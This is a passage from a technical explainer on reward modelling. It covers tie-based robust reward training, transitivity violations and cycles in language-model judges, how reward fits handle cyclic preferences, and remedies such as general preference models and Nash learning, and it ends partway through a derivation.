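The robust reward model (RRM) method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues does not require choosing a feature to edit. It takes two replies written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. For example, a long recipe and a short poem are equally useless as answers to a question about tax, so a reward model that scores the recipe higher is probably responding to something unrelated to the question, such as length. The method also adds pairs in which a reply to the current prompt is preferred to a reply written for another prompt.

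They started with 700,000 preference pairs and a model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads two replies together and gives the probability that one is better. They kept a new pair only if this probability differed from the pair's label by at least 0.2. Neutral pairs have a label of 0.5, so they were kept only if the model's log-odds were at least 0.85 in either direction. This makes the filter work much like selection by margin.

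Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell on reasoning tasks from 94.6% to 90.6%. The effect on optimisation was larger. With best-of-64 sampling, replies chosen by the ordinary model averaged 2,992 characters and had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.5% against GPT-4. Those chosen by RRM averaged 1,770 characters and had a win rate of 62.8%. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised the win rate by about 4 points with the ordinary model and 15 with RRM.

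Little of this gain came from the ties. Without the neutral pairs, a policy trained with DPO on the reward model's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7%, compared with 52.5% for the full method and 33.5% for the ordinary model. Most of the gain evidently came from the pairs with an off-topic loser.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues also note that their theory doesn't cover neutral pairs, because two replies to different prompts generally differ in relevant features too. If one is clearly written and the other is muddled, labelling them a tie also reduces the reward for clarity.

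### When the two outputs are not really equal

An imperfect edit causes the same problem. Deleting an emoji leaves the text intact, but shortening a reply may remove a caveat the reader needed. The label of 0.5 then shrinks the weight on completeness as well as the weight on length. Small errors do little harm if they are as likely to favour the long version as the short one, because the direct shrinkage of a weight grows with the square of the difference. A quality difference a tenth the size of the length difference has a hundredth of the effect. But the errors don't cancel if shortening nearly always makes replies worse.

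One way to cover irrelevant features that nobody has listed, based on the researchers' account, is to ask a language model to change a reply in many ways without changing its quality, then have people or a judge check the result. Any irrelevant feature that happens to vary across the ties should lose weight. The language-model experiments tested only features the researchers had chosen and could edit exactly.

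The check is limited by the judge's biases. A judge that favours length won't rate a reply and its padded copy as equal, but it may report a tie between a correct short reply and a longer one with a mistake, because the extra length makes up for the error. Training on that tie teaches the reward model the same trade-off between length and accuracy. In the comments below the researchers' account, one reader raised a related objection about replies that merely look good to a fallible judge. The respondent conceded that tie training can't go beyond the most careful assessment available, but argued that it can still reduce the reward for looking good at a glance. If an edit is known to be harmless, the engineer can avoid the problem by labelling the pair a tie without using the judge.

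Even good ties leave some weight on the irrelevant feature, which optimisation can exploit. In the earlier example, a reply might be longer than its rival by 20 times the typical length difference between training replies. Without ties, the extra length adds 5.3 to its reward, which multiplies its odds against the rival by about 200 at a penalty weight of 1. With the strongly contrasting ties, it adds 1.4 and multiplies the odds by 4. Cutting the penalty weight to a quarter would undo this improvement.

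A neural network's reward may also be flat over the range that the ties cover but rise beyond it. For example, ties between replies with up to eight emojis don't determine the reward for a reply with eighty, which a policy might produce if each emoji raised its reward. The engineer should label such a reply the loser, not a tie, because eighty emojis make it harder to read.

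## How often do language-model judgements form cycles, and why?

Cycles are the only pattern of judgements that single-number rewards cannot fit. Full cycles seem to be rare when models judge chat replies, but milder inconsistencies are common, and researchers haven't settled what causes them.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.7. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.8, the larger of the other two probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model requires 0.90, because the log-odds of 1.39 and 0.85 add up to 2.23.

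| Probability of A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.85 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 0.60 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 0.40 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the third row, the majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third, but A beats C less often than it beats B, even though B usually beats C. Only the last row contains a cycle of majority choices.

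Chance alone can also produce cycles when the judge gives one verdict per pair. In the first row, where the judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly, single verdicts would form a cycle about 11% of the time. For three equally good outputs, they would form one 25% of the time. Only repeated verdicts or token probabilities can show that the probabilities themselves are inconsistent.

### Three ways to measure violations

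Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three chat models' replies to the same instruction in pairs. They counted any average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Their percentage of non-transitive cases is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts fit no ranking, even one that allows ties. Of the 27 possible combinations of win, tie and loss, 14 are non-transitive, but only two of those are full cycles. If A ties with B and B ties with C, for example, a win for A over C also counts as non-transitive.

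The second measure, the soft deviation, uses Bradley–Terry to predict each pair's probability from the other two pairs' probabilities. It then averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero when they match. In the third row of the table, the predicted probability of A over C is 0.90 and the observed one is 0.60.

The soft deviation can also be high for a judge that is consistent but overconfident. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.99 to A over B, B over C and A over C. These judgements contain no cycle, but A and B beat C by the same log-odds, so Bradley–Terry predicts 0.5 for A over B. With natural logarithms, the deviation is 0.13, and GPT-4-Turbo's averages in the study were between 0.11 and 0.14. A high value may therefore reflect poorly calibrated probabilities more than an inconsistent ranking.

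The third measure, the strong-transitivity deficit, comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). They rank the items by average win probability. For every triple in that order, they calculate how far the first item's probability of beating the third falls below what strong transitivity requires, then average these shortfalls. The shortfall is 0.2 in the third row. Sampling error also creates shortfalls, so the deficit is hard to interpret without a simulation of how large it would be by chance.

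### Rates on chat replies

Xu and colleagues used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long superseded. They averaged token probabilities over both orders of the replies, with two calls per order. The table gives the percentage of non-transitive cases for four sets of three models, with and without the band that counts as a tie:

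| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.3% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when the three models being compared were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo violated it often regardless of how close they were, but almost entirely because of the tie band. On more than 96% of instructions, its choice on at least one pair changed with the order of the two responses. Averaging over the two orders left many of its probabilities near 0.5, where small differences decided whether a pair counted as a tie.

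Without the band, the weaker judge produced few cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long replies, determined its choices in that case. A judge that always picks the longer reply never forms a cycle, so a low cycle rate is not evidence of good judgement.

Position bias explains part of GPT-4-Turbo's rate of transitivity violations. When the three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 violated transitivity, compared with 67 of the other 588. This comparison exaggerates the effect of position, because choices are most likely to change with the order when the replies are close, and ties are also more common then. A better test compared averaging over both orders with using a single random order. Averaging reduced violations by 17% to 44%, with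 the smallest reduction for the three close models.

Reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo's choices depend less on order but violate transitivity more often. For the close models, the number of instructions with consistent choices in both orders rose from 217 to 301, while violations rose from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie band. Xu and colleagues think that reasoning brings out conflicting criteria. It may also contribute by sharpening the final token probabilities, since two confident but opposite verdicts average to almost exactly 0.5.

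These cycles occur on individual instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle of majority choices among 20 chat models when they averaged over the whole benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be consistent even when judgements of individual replies form cycles, and a reward model has to score individual replies.

### Most violations involve ties

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most violations of transitivity involved two ties rather than starting with two wins. Their baseline recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the replies. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets of replies contained a violation. Each set held four or five replies and counted if at least one triple in it was a violation. If violations occurred independently, the rate per triple would be about 2% to 4%.

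They then summed the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both orders and took the most likely outcome. Another version kept the verdict from the order in which the text was more predictable to the judge. Their method cut the rate to 4.4%. Some of this reduction follows from how the rate is defined, because fewer ties leave fewer chances to violate transitivity.

A judge with a single coherent scale can produce such violations too. Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the judge cannot detect a gap smaller than 1.1. It reports ties between A and B and between B and C, but picks A over C. The Rao–Kupper model of ties uses this kind of threshold.

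The pattern appears to persist in newer work. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which ties caused 85% to 90% of transitivity violations, and consistency did not rise steadily with a judge's capability. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also argues that even a calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on close pairs. Most published violation rates therefore reflect judges' limited ability to tell close answers apart more than they reflect cyclic preferences.

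### Cycles created when reading the scores

A cycle can also come from the way an engineer turns scores into preferences. In their study of judgement distributions, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using the probabilities that a judge gives to scores from 1 to 9. Choosing the output that would more often receive the higher score can create a cycle, whereas choosing the one with the higher mean, median or most likely score cannot, because each output then keeps the same number in every comparison.

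Suppose that a judge scores three outputs separately and spreads its probability equally over three scores for each:

| Output | Possible scores | Mean |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the engineer draws one score for each output, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Comparing quantiles makes the cycle stronger. When lowest is compared with lowest, middle with middle and highest with highest, A beats B in two of the three comparisons, as does B against C and C against A. Comparing means gives a three-way tie. An engineer who sees cycles in labels made from score distributions should therefore check the method of comparison before attributing them to the judge.

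### Can noise around one ranking explain the violations?

Chawla and colleagues asked whether random error around a single ranking could explain the violations. They gave seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, using four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, and had to pick one item each time.

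In a random utility model, each item has a fixed score, and the judge adds random noise to both scores before picking the higher one. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, strong transitivity must hold. Bradley–Terry is one such model. To cover the others, Chawla and colleagues fitted a flexible curve in which win probability rises with the difference in average win rate. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared the deficit in each with the observed deficit. The curve uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores, and this approximation matters most when the excess over chance is small.

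The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

To rule out wording and order as causes, the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of the two, and the excess remained. But fixing the order doesn't remove position bias, because the same member of each pair always comes first. Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and that coming first adds 1 to an item's log-odds of winning. If C comes first against both others and A comes first against B, A beats B with probability 0.82 but C with only 0.73, so position bias alone violates strong transitivity.

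The main test pools both orders equally, so a constant position effect cannot explain its result. But it also pools the four wordings, and a judge might rank the items differently under each, which could explain the result. Averaging over the two orders within each wording would rule out both explanations.

Noise that differs between items could also break strong transitivity, even if the judge has a single ranking. Suppose the average scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the judge's score for C varies widely (a standard deviation of 4, against 0.35 for the others). The judge picks A over B with probability 0.98, but A over C with probability only 0.69. The test therefore rejects a broad class of noise models, but not every model with a single ranking.

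### Several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each comparison. This can produce cycles, as Condorcet showed for elections in the eighteenth century. If a judge uses the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3.

Their mixture Bradley–Terry model gives each ranking k a weight πₖ, its own rewards and its own lapse rate αₖ:

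P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ)].

The fit allows up to five rankings. The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 5 when all five have equal weight. The table gives this number, followed in brackets by the median excess of the strong-transitivity deficit over chance in the tests with fixed wording and order. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

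| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (0.078) | 4.1 (0.021) | 1.6* (0.024) | 3.0 (0.017) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (0.026) | 2.0 (0.019) | 2.0 (0.012) | 2.2 (0.017) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (0.086) | 1.0 (0.041) | 1.0 (0.028) | 1.0 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (0.033) | 1.0 (0.031) | 3.1 (0.011) | 1.0 (0.011) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (0.092) | 1.0 (0.077) | 3.5* (0.058) | 4.9 (0.063) |
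| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (0.039) | 4.5 (0.055) | 1.9 (0.038) | 3.0 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (0.086) | 3.0* (not given) | 1.0 (0.017) | 1.1 (0.0002) |

The best evidence for the mixture is that, in most cases, it predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, with or without a lapse rate. The largest gains were on half-lives and moral dilemmas. For these tests, the researchers held out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time.

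Some of the rankings also make sense. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives. The components for cities seem to reflect patchy knowledge more than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the dominant one.

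But several rankings cannot fully explain the violations. In eight combinations of model and task, the fit had only one component even though the test showed significant violations. One ranking with a constant lapse rate always satisfies strong transitivity, so the fitted model cannot reproduce those violations. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one component and one of the largest excesses in the table. On the same task, DeepSeek-R1 14B had about four components, but its excess was less than a third as large.

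Two of the fits also came close to the limit of five components, where the method recovered known rankings less accurately in simulations. Because the mixture pooled all wordings and both orders, a component might reflect a particular prompt instead of a stable set of values.

### Attributes that change weight

A judge may also apply one rule that gives different attributes more weight in different pairs. Suppose that it decides by accuracy when one reply is much more accurate, and by style otherwise:

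| Reply | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

If a judge ignores accuracy differences of 1 point and decides those comparisons on style, its judgements can form a cycle. For example, B may be 1 point more accurate than A, and C 1 point more accurate than B, while A has better style than B and B has better style than C. A then beats B and B beats C on style, but C beats A because it is 2 points more accurate. The judge would produce this cycle on every run, without noise, position bias or a second ranking.

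Repeated verdicts on the same pairs can distinguish this explanation from a mixture of rankings. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 2 under any mixture of rankings, including the one Chawla and colleagues fitted. If a judge gives each statement a probability of 0.9, the total is 2.7, so its choices must depend on the pair in some other way.

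Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several attributes and correlated noise as alternatives, but fitted only the mixture. Their results are good evidence against a single ranking with identical, independent noise, but weaker evidence for several coherent rankings, because a model with shifting attributes might predict the held-out choices just as well.

### Do these results apply to reward fitting?

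The city and half-life tasks resemble comparisons between replies whose quality depends on a fact the judge knows only partly. This uncertainty could disrupt every comparison involving the affected reply. The jokes and moral dilemmas are closer to prompts on which people's tastes or values differ. In all four tasks, however, the items are short and the prompt names one criterion. Chat replies differ in accuracy, length, tone and safety at once, so the judge has more opportunity to weight these attributes differently from one comparison to the next.

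The rates themselves should not be carried over, because Chawla and colleagues report strong-transitivity violations for DeepSeek-R1 14B on cities in 5.7% of triples in one place and 42% in another, where they also give 12% for Gemma 4 31B. Even the lower figures count violations of strong transitivity, most of which need not be cycles.

The AlpacaEval results are closer to reward fitting because the judge compares replies to the same instruction. However, those replies came from different chat models, while engineers often sample several replies from one policy. Replies from one policy are likely to be closer in quality, so the rate for the three closely matched models is probably the best guide. Optimisation may narrow the differences further as the policy converges on one kind of reply.

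Many preference datasets contain only two replies per prompt, so no cycle can appear within a prompt, even if the judge would produce one given a third reply. Cycles can appear in the NetHack data because the same messages recur across many pairs. To measure how often cycles occur in chat data, an engineer can sample at least three replies to some prompts and have the judge compare every pair several times in both orders. Some of those replies should come from an optimised policy, since a judge that is consistent on ordinary replies may weigh attributes differently when one attribute is extreme.

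## What reward does a fit return when the judgements form cycles?

A fit to cyclic judgements still gives every output a reward. It keeps the part of the judge's log-odds that a single scale can express and drops the rest. The rewards also depend on which pairs the judge compared, so two engineers with the same judge and the same outputs can get different rewards.

### The cycle-sum condition

Under Bradley–Terry, each log-odds equals a reward gap. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the gaps cancel:

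(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Rewards can therefore reproduce the judge's log-odds only if those log-odds also sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this condition is also sufficient if the comparisons connect all the outputs. One output's reward can be set to 0, and each other output's reward is then the sum of the log-odds along any path to it from the first. All paths to an output give the same sum because the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

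The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. In the previous section's example, a judge preferred A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with 0.7 and A to C with 0.6. These preferences fit the ranking A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83 rather than zero, so no rewards reproduce all three probabilities.

### What the fit keeps and what it drops

Any set of log-odds splits into two parts. Write ℓᵢⱼ for the log-odds of output i over output j. Then

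ℓᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ,

where the gaps rᵢ − rⱼ are the part that rewards can express and cᵢⱼ circulates around loops. If the judge compares every pair of n outputs equally often, rᵢ is the sum of output i's log-odds against the others, divided by n. The circulating part then sums to zero at each output, so it favours none of them overall.

This is the Hodge decomposition, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applied to ranking options from votes. It also separates circulation around triples from circulation around longer loops that can't be divided into triples whose options were all compared with each other. In a sparse dataset, a search for cyclic triples can therefore miss some of the circulation.

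Suppose the judge prefers output A to B, B to C and C to A, each with log-odds of 1. Every output has one win and one equally strong loss, so all three rewards are equal. The judge was 73% confident in every verdict, yet the fitted probabilities are all 50%. Optimising these rewards therefore has the same effect as if the judge had been indifferent between the outputs.

Now suppose that the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 between A and C:

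| Comparison | Judge's log-odds | Part that rewards express | Circulating part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The circulating part is the same as in the first example. What remains corresponds to rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

The cross-entropy fit gives slightly different rewards, about 0.86, 0.11 and 0. Its loss is lowest when each output's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as its labels. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit therefore ranks outputs by their average win rates, here 69%, 43% and 38%. Xing proves that the fitted rewards approach the Hodge rewards as the log-odds become small.

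He also calculates that, for small log-odds, the circulating part raises the lowest achievable loss by about one eighth of that part's mean square. In the first example the mean square is 1, so the formula gives an extra loss of 0.125, while the actual figure is 0.111.

Xing looked for circulation in human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 32 chat models and 15,001 votes without ties. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but p rose to 0.06 when ties counted as half a win. These votes compare chat models, not individual replies, but they show that a single scale can fit data well despite a statistically significant violation of the condition.

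### A wrong ranking from correct verdicts

Circulation can also make the fit rank outputs in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. The judge favours the better output in every pair but notices some differences more easily than others. Suppose it prefers A to B and A to C with log-odds of 0.4, and B to C with log-odds of 2. A wins 60% of its comparisons, whereas B wins 64% because it beats C about 88% of the time. The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so optimisation would favour B.

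More verdicts of the same kind would not correct this error, because the fit already uses the exact probabilities. The probabilities alone also cannot show whether a choice was close because the outputs are nearly equal or because the judge missed an important difference. Xing's argument concerns human evaluators with limited attention, but the same arithmetic applies to a language model that overlooks a subtle mistake.

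### The reward depends on which pairs the judge compares

Removing the comparison between A and C from the example with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0 leaves no loop, so the fit reproduces the other two log-odds exactly. The reward gap between A and C is then 2 + 1 = 3, which predicts that A would beat C 95% of the time, although the judge gave them even odds.

The table shows the fitted rewards as the A–C comparison becomes more common. The judge's probabilities stay the same throughout.

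| A–C comparisons for each A–B and each B–C comparison | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0 |

In the last row, B has a lower reward than C, even though the judge prefers B to C 73% of the time. If the log-odds summed to zero around the loop, all four rows would be identical.

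Because reward gaps add up along a chain, one missing comparison matters more in a longer loop. Suppose that each of eleven outputs beats the next with log-odds of 1, and the last beats the first by the same amount. With all eleven comparisons, the fitted rewards are equal. Without the comparison between the last and the first, the first output's reward is 10 higher than the last's, although the judge prefers the last.

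Comparisons between outputs of very different quality are likely to be missing in practice, because engineers often pair outputs of similar quality, where the judge's verdicts seem most informative. To test whether the fit overstates the gap between distant outputs, an engineer can have the judge compare outputs from opposite ends of the fitted scale and check whether the judge's log-odds are much smaller than the fitted gap.

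Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited data, the fitted reward depends on the policy that generates the pairs, because each output's score reflects the outputs it was compared with. In principle, a model that takes both outputs as input and predicts the winner avoids this dependence, though it can still be wrong about kinds of pairs that were rare in its training data.

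*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses the worst case for a population with differing preferences. It divides the highest average benefit that people could have got by the average benefit they get from the trained policy. For reward fitting, this ratio can grow exponentially with the sharpness of people's choices. If the two outputs in a pair are not sampled independently, the ratio has no upper bound.

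The model's features also matter, because outputs with identical features must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss into a part from outputs the model can't distinguish and a part from inconsistent preferences among outputs it can distinguish. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles.

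In their experiments on jokes, types of sushi and chat replies, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain that minimum, because a model can ignore extra features, so adding them never raises its best possible loss. The result does support the narrower conclusion that a larger reward model won't remove the loss caused by cycles.

### Which remedies still give a reward?

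Some remedies for cycles still give an agent one number for each state or reply, while others supply only comparisons:

| Remedy | What the agent receives | Can it represent a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering cyclic data | One fixed reward per output | No |
| Averaging judges or orders before the fit | One fixed reward per output | No |
| Mixture of rewards | Several rewards per output, which need weights | Yes, within limits |
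| General preference model | A score for each pair | Yes |
| Reward plus a cyclic part | One reward per output and a score for each pair | Yes |
| Nash learning | A win rate that changes with the policy | Yes |

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to judges' choices but trained no policy with it. A weighted average of its rewards gives an agent one number per output, so the average can no longer represent a cycle.

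### Filtering cyclic data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, filtered the data used to train a judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large language model, compare 14 chat models' replies to each question in both orders, and treated conflicting verdicts as ties. They then identified groups of replies in which a chain of preferences or ties leads from any reply to any other and back. Within each group, they ranked the replies by number of wins and kept only the verdicts that agreed with that ranking, which removed about 20% of the data.

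They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full or the filtered data, and tested it on replies from seven other chat models. Filtering reduced the share of replies in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts were removed. Both shares look high partly because one upset, such as the worst reply beating the best, can put all seven replies in a single group.

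Filtering made the judge considerably more consistent, but its agreement with human choices rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The experiment did not include fitting a reward model or training a policy.

Filtering out contradictory judgements creates another problem when the labels are hard. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best fit gives all three the same reward. Deleting the third judgement leaves a perfect ranking, and nothing then limits the gaps between the fitted rewards. An engineer who filters therefore needs to limit the gaps by other means, such as soft labels or a penalty on large rewards.

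### Averaging judges or orders

Averaging over both orders of a pair reduces the circulation caused by position bias, as the tests on GPT-4-Turbo showed, but it requires a second call to the judge. Averaging can't remove cycles that come from the outputs themselves.

Averaging several judges reduces their individual errors but can create cycles. Dong and colleagues assume that each person follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and show that the average of their probabilities need not follow it. Suppose three judges rank the outputs A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, each with a reward gap of 2 between neighbours. Two judges prefer A to B with probability 0.88, and the third with probability 0.02. The average is 0.59, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

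Averaging the judges' log-odds avoids this. If each judge's log-odds sum to zero around every loop, so does their average, and in this example all three pairs become ties. But very confident judges dominate the average. One judge with a probability of 0.9999 outweighs four with a probability of 0.1. The average also no longer estimates the share of judges who prefer an output, which is often what the label should represent.

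### General preference models

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces each output's reward with a list of numbers, v, and calculates the log-odds of i over j as

sᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

The matrix W is chosen so that swapping the outputs reverses the sign of the log-odds. With two numbers per output, each output can be a point on a circle, and the log-odds between two outputs depend on the sine of the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly around the circle can reproduce the first example exactly, with each output beating the next by 1. The model processes each output once, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of outputs, whereas a model that takes outputs in pairs has to process every pair.

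The circle has no room for a clear winner, however. A point beats only the points in one half of the circle, and three evenly spaced points never fit into one half. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists can solve this case, but that for any fixed length some cycle still leaves no room for an output that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward:

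sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

An output with a high enough reward is preferred to every output in a cycle. The formula has the same form as the Hodge decomposition, but the fitted parts don't separate as cleanly. In one trained model, the average of v was far from zero, so the second term can also represent a preference for some outputs over all others. An agent that received only r would miss that preference.

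The gains in accuracy were small. On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four replies, the best hybrid scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best general preference model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 70.95%, and the other two both scored 70.1%. Changes to the hybrid's design had effects almost as large. Removing one constraint raised the score of a larger Llama version from 70.7% to 71.3%. The benchmark mostly measures whether a model ranks correct replies above incorrect ones, which doesn't require modelling cycles.

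Huang and colleagues also trained chat models. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while Bradley–Terry won 40.9%. But in the first round, their training schedule doubled the weight of the ordinary reward and left out the cyclic part. In the third round, the cyclic part still had only 42% of its normal weight. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that modelling cycles helps.

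### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues train a model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, instead of giving each reply a fixed reward. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If two players both use this policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. For the symmetric cycle, the policy chooses A, B and C a third of the time each.

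In the second example, always choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of A and C with at least 38% A. B appears in none of these equilibria, although the reward fit ranks it above C. This is because B loses heavily to A, and that loss counts for more when the policy often produces A.

The reward optimiser and the Nash policy differ most when people disagree. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If they make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, A has a slightly higher fitted reward than the others, and an optimiser with no penalty for leaving the reference policy always chooses it. If the first group grows to 35% and the others shrink equally, the optimiser always chooses B instead. The Nash policy moves only from 34%, 34% and 32% for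 A, B and C to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%. Adding the penalty would make the optimiser's change smaller too, because the reward gap between A and B is only about 0.03 in the first case.

Nash learning still gives a reinforcement-learning algorithm a number to maximise. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several attempts from the current policy, compare them in pairs, and reward each attempt with its win rate. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, this method consistently found the equilibrium, whereas training with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. It also learned from less data when the preferences came from one reward.

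An output's win rate depends on what the current policy produces. In the second example, C wins 38% of its comparisons against A and B. Once the policy produces only A and C, in equal shares, C's win rate rises to 50%. An engineer who needs a fixed number can measure win rates against a fixed set of outputs, but the choice of that set then affects the reward.

The method needs many comparisons. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, or 56 calls to a judge that sees each pair in both orders. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes another difficulty. With standard self-play, the latest policy circles around the equilibrium, and only the average of all past policies settles there. Using that average means storing and running many language models, which takes a lot of memory and compute. A penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference makes the latest policy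 settle, but at a different equilibrium. The paper's method periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, which in theory leads to the original equilibrium.

### When a cycle reflects a real trade-off

Some cycles may be worth keeping. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cyclic human preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. The previous section's judge behaves this way, since it decided by accuracy when the difference in accuracy was large and by style otherwise. Each of its verdicts is evidence of when accuracy outweighs style, and filtering out cycles would delete some of that evidence as an error.

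This is a good argument against treating every cycle as bad data, but keeping the verdicts doesn't preserve the trade-off in a single reward, because the fit discards the circulating part. Deleting verdicts can make the reward worse by changing which pairs it is fitted to, as in the example where the A–C gap grew to 3.

If a cycle disappears when the judge compares each pair repeatedly in both orders, averaging the judgements is enough. If it persists, the engineer can ask the judge about accuracy and style separately and fit a reward to each. A weighted sum then gives the agent a single reward, but the engineer has to choose the weights explicitly, because the judge's cyclic verdicts don't determine how much gain in style makes up for a loss of accuracy.

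## How do label errors grow when the reward is optimised?

When a model is optimised under a KL penalty, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards. A label error too small to change a reward model's accuracy can therefore make a rare output common.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives output y in reply to some prompt. Written out in full, the KL-penalised objective with penalty weight τ (β in many papers) is

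Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − τ(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

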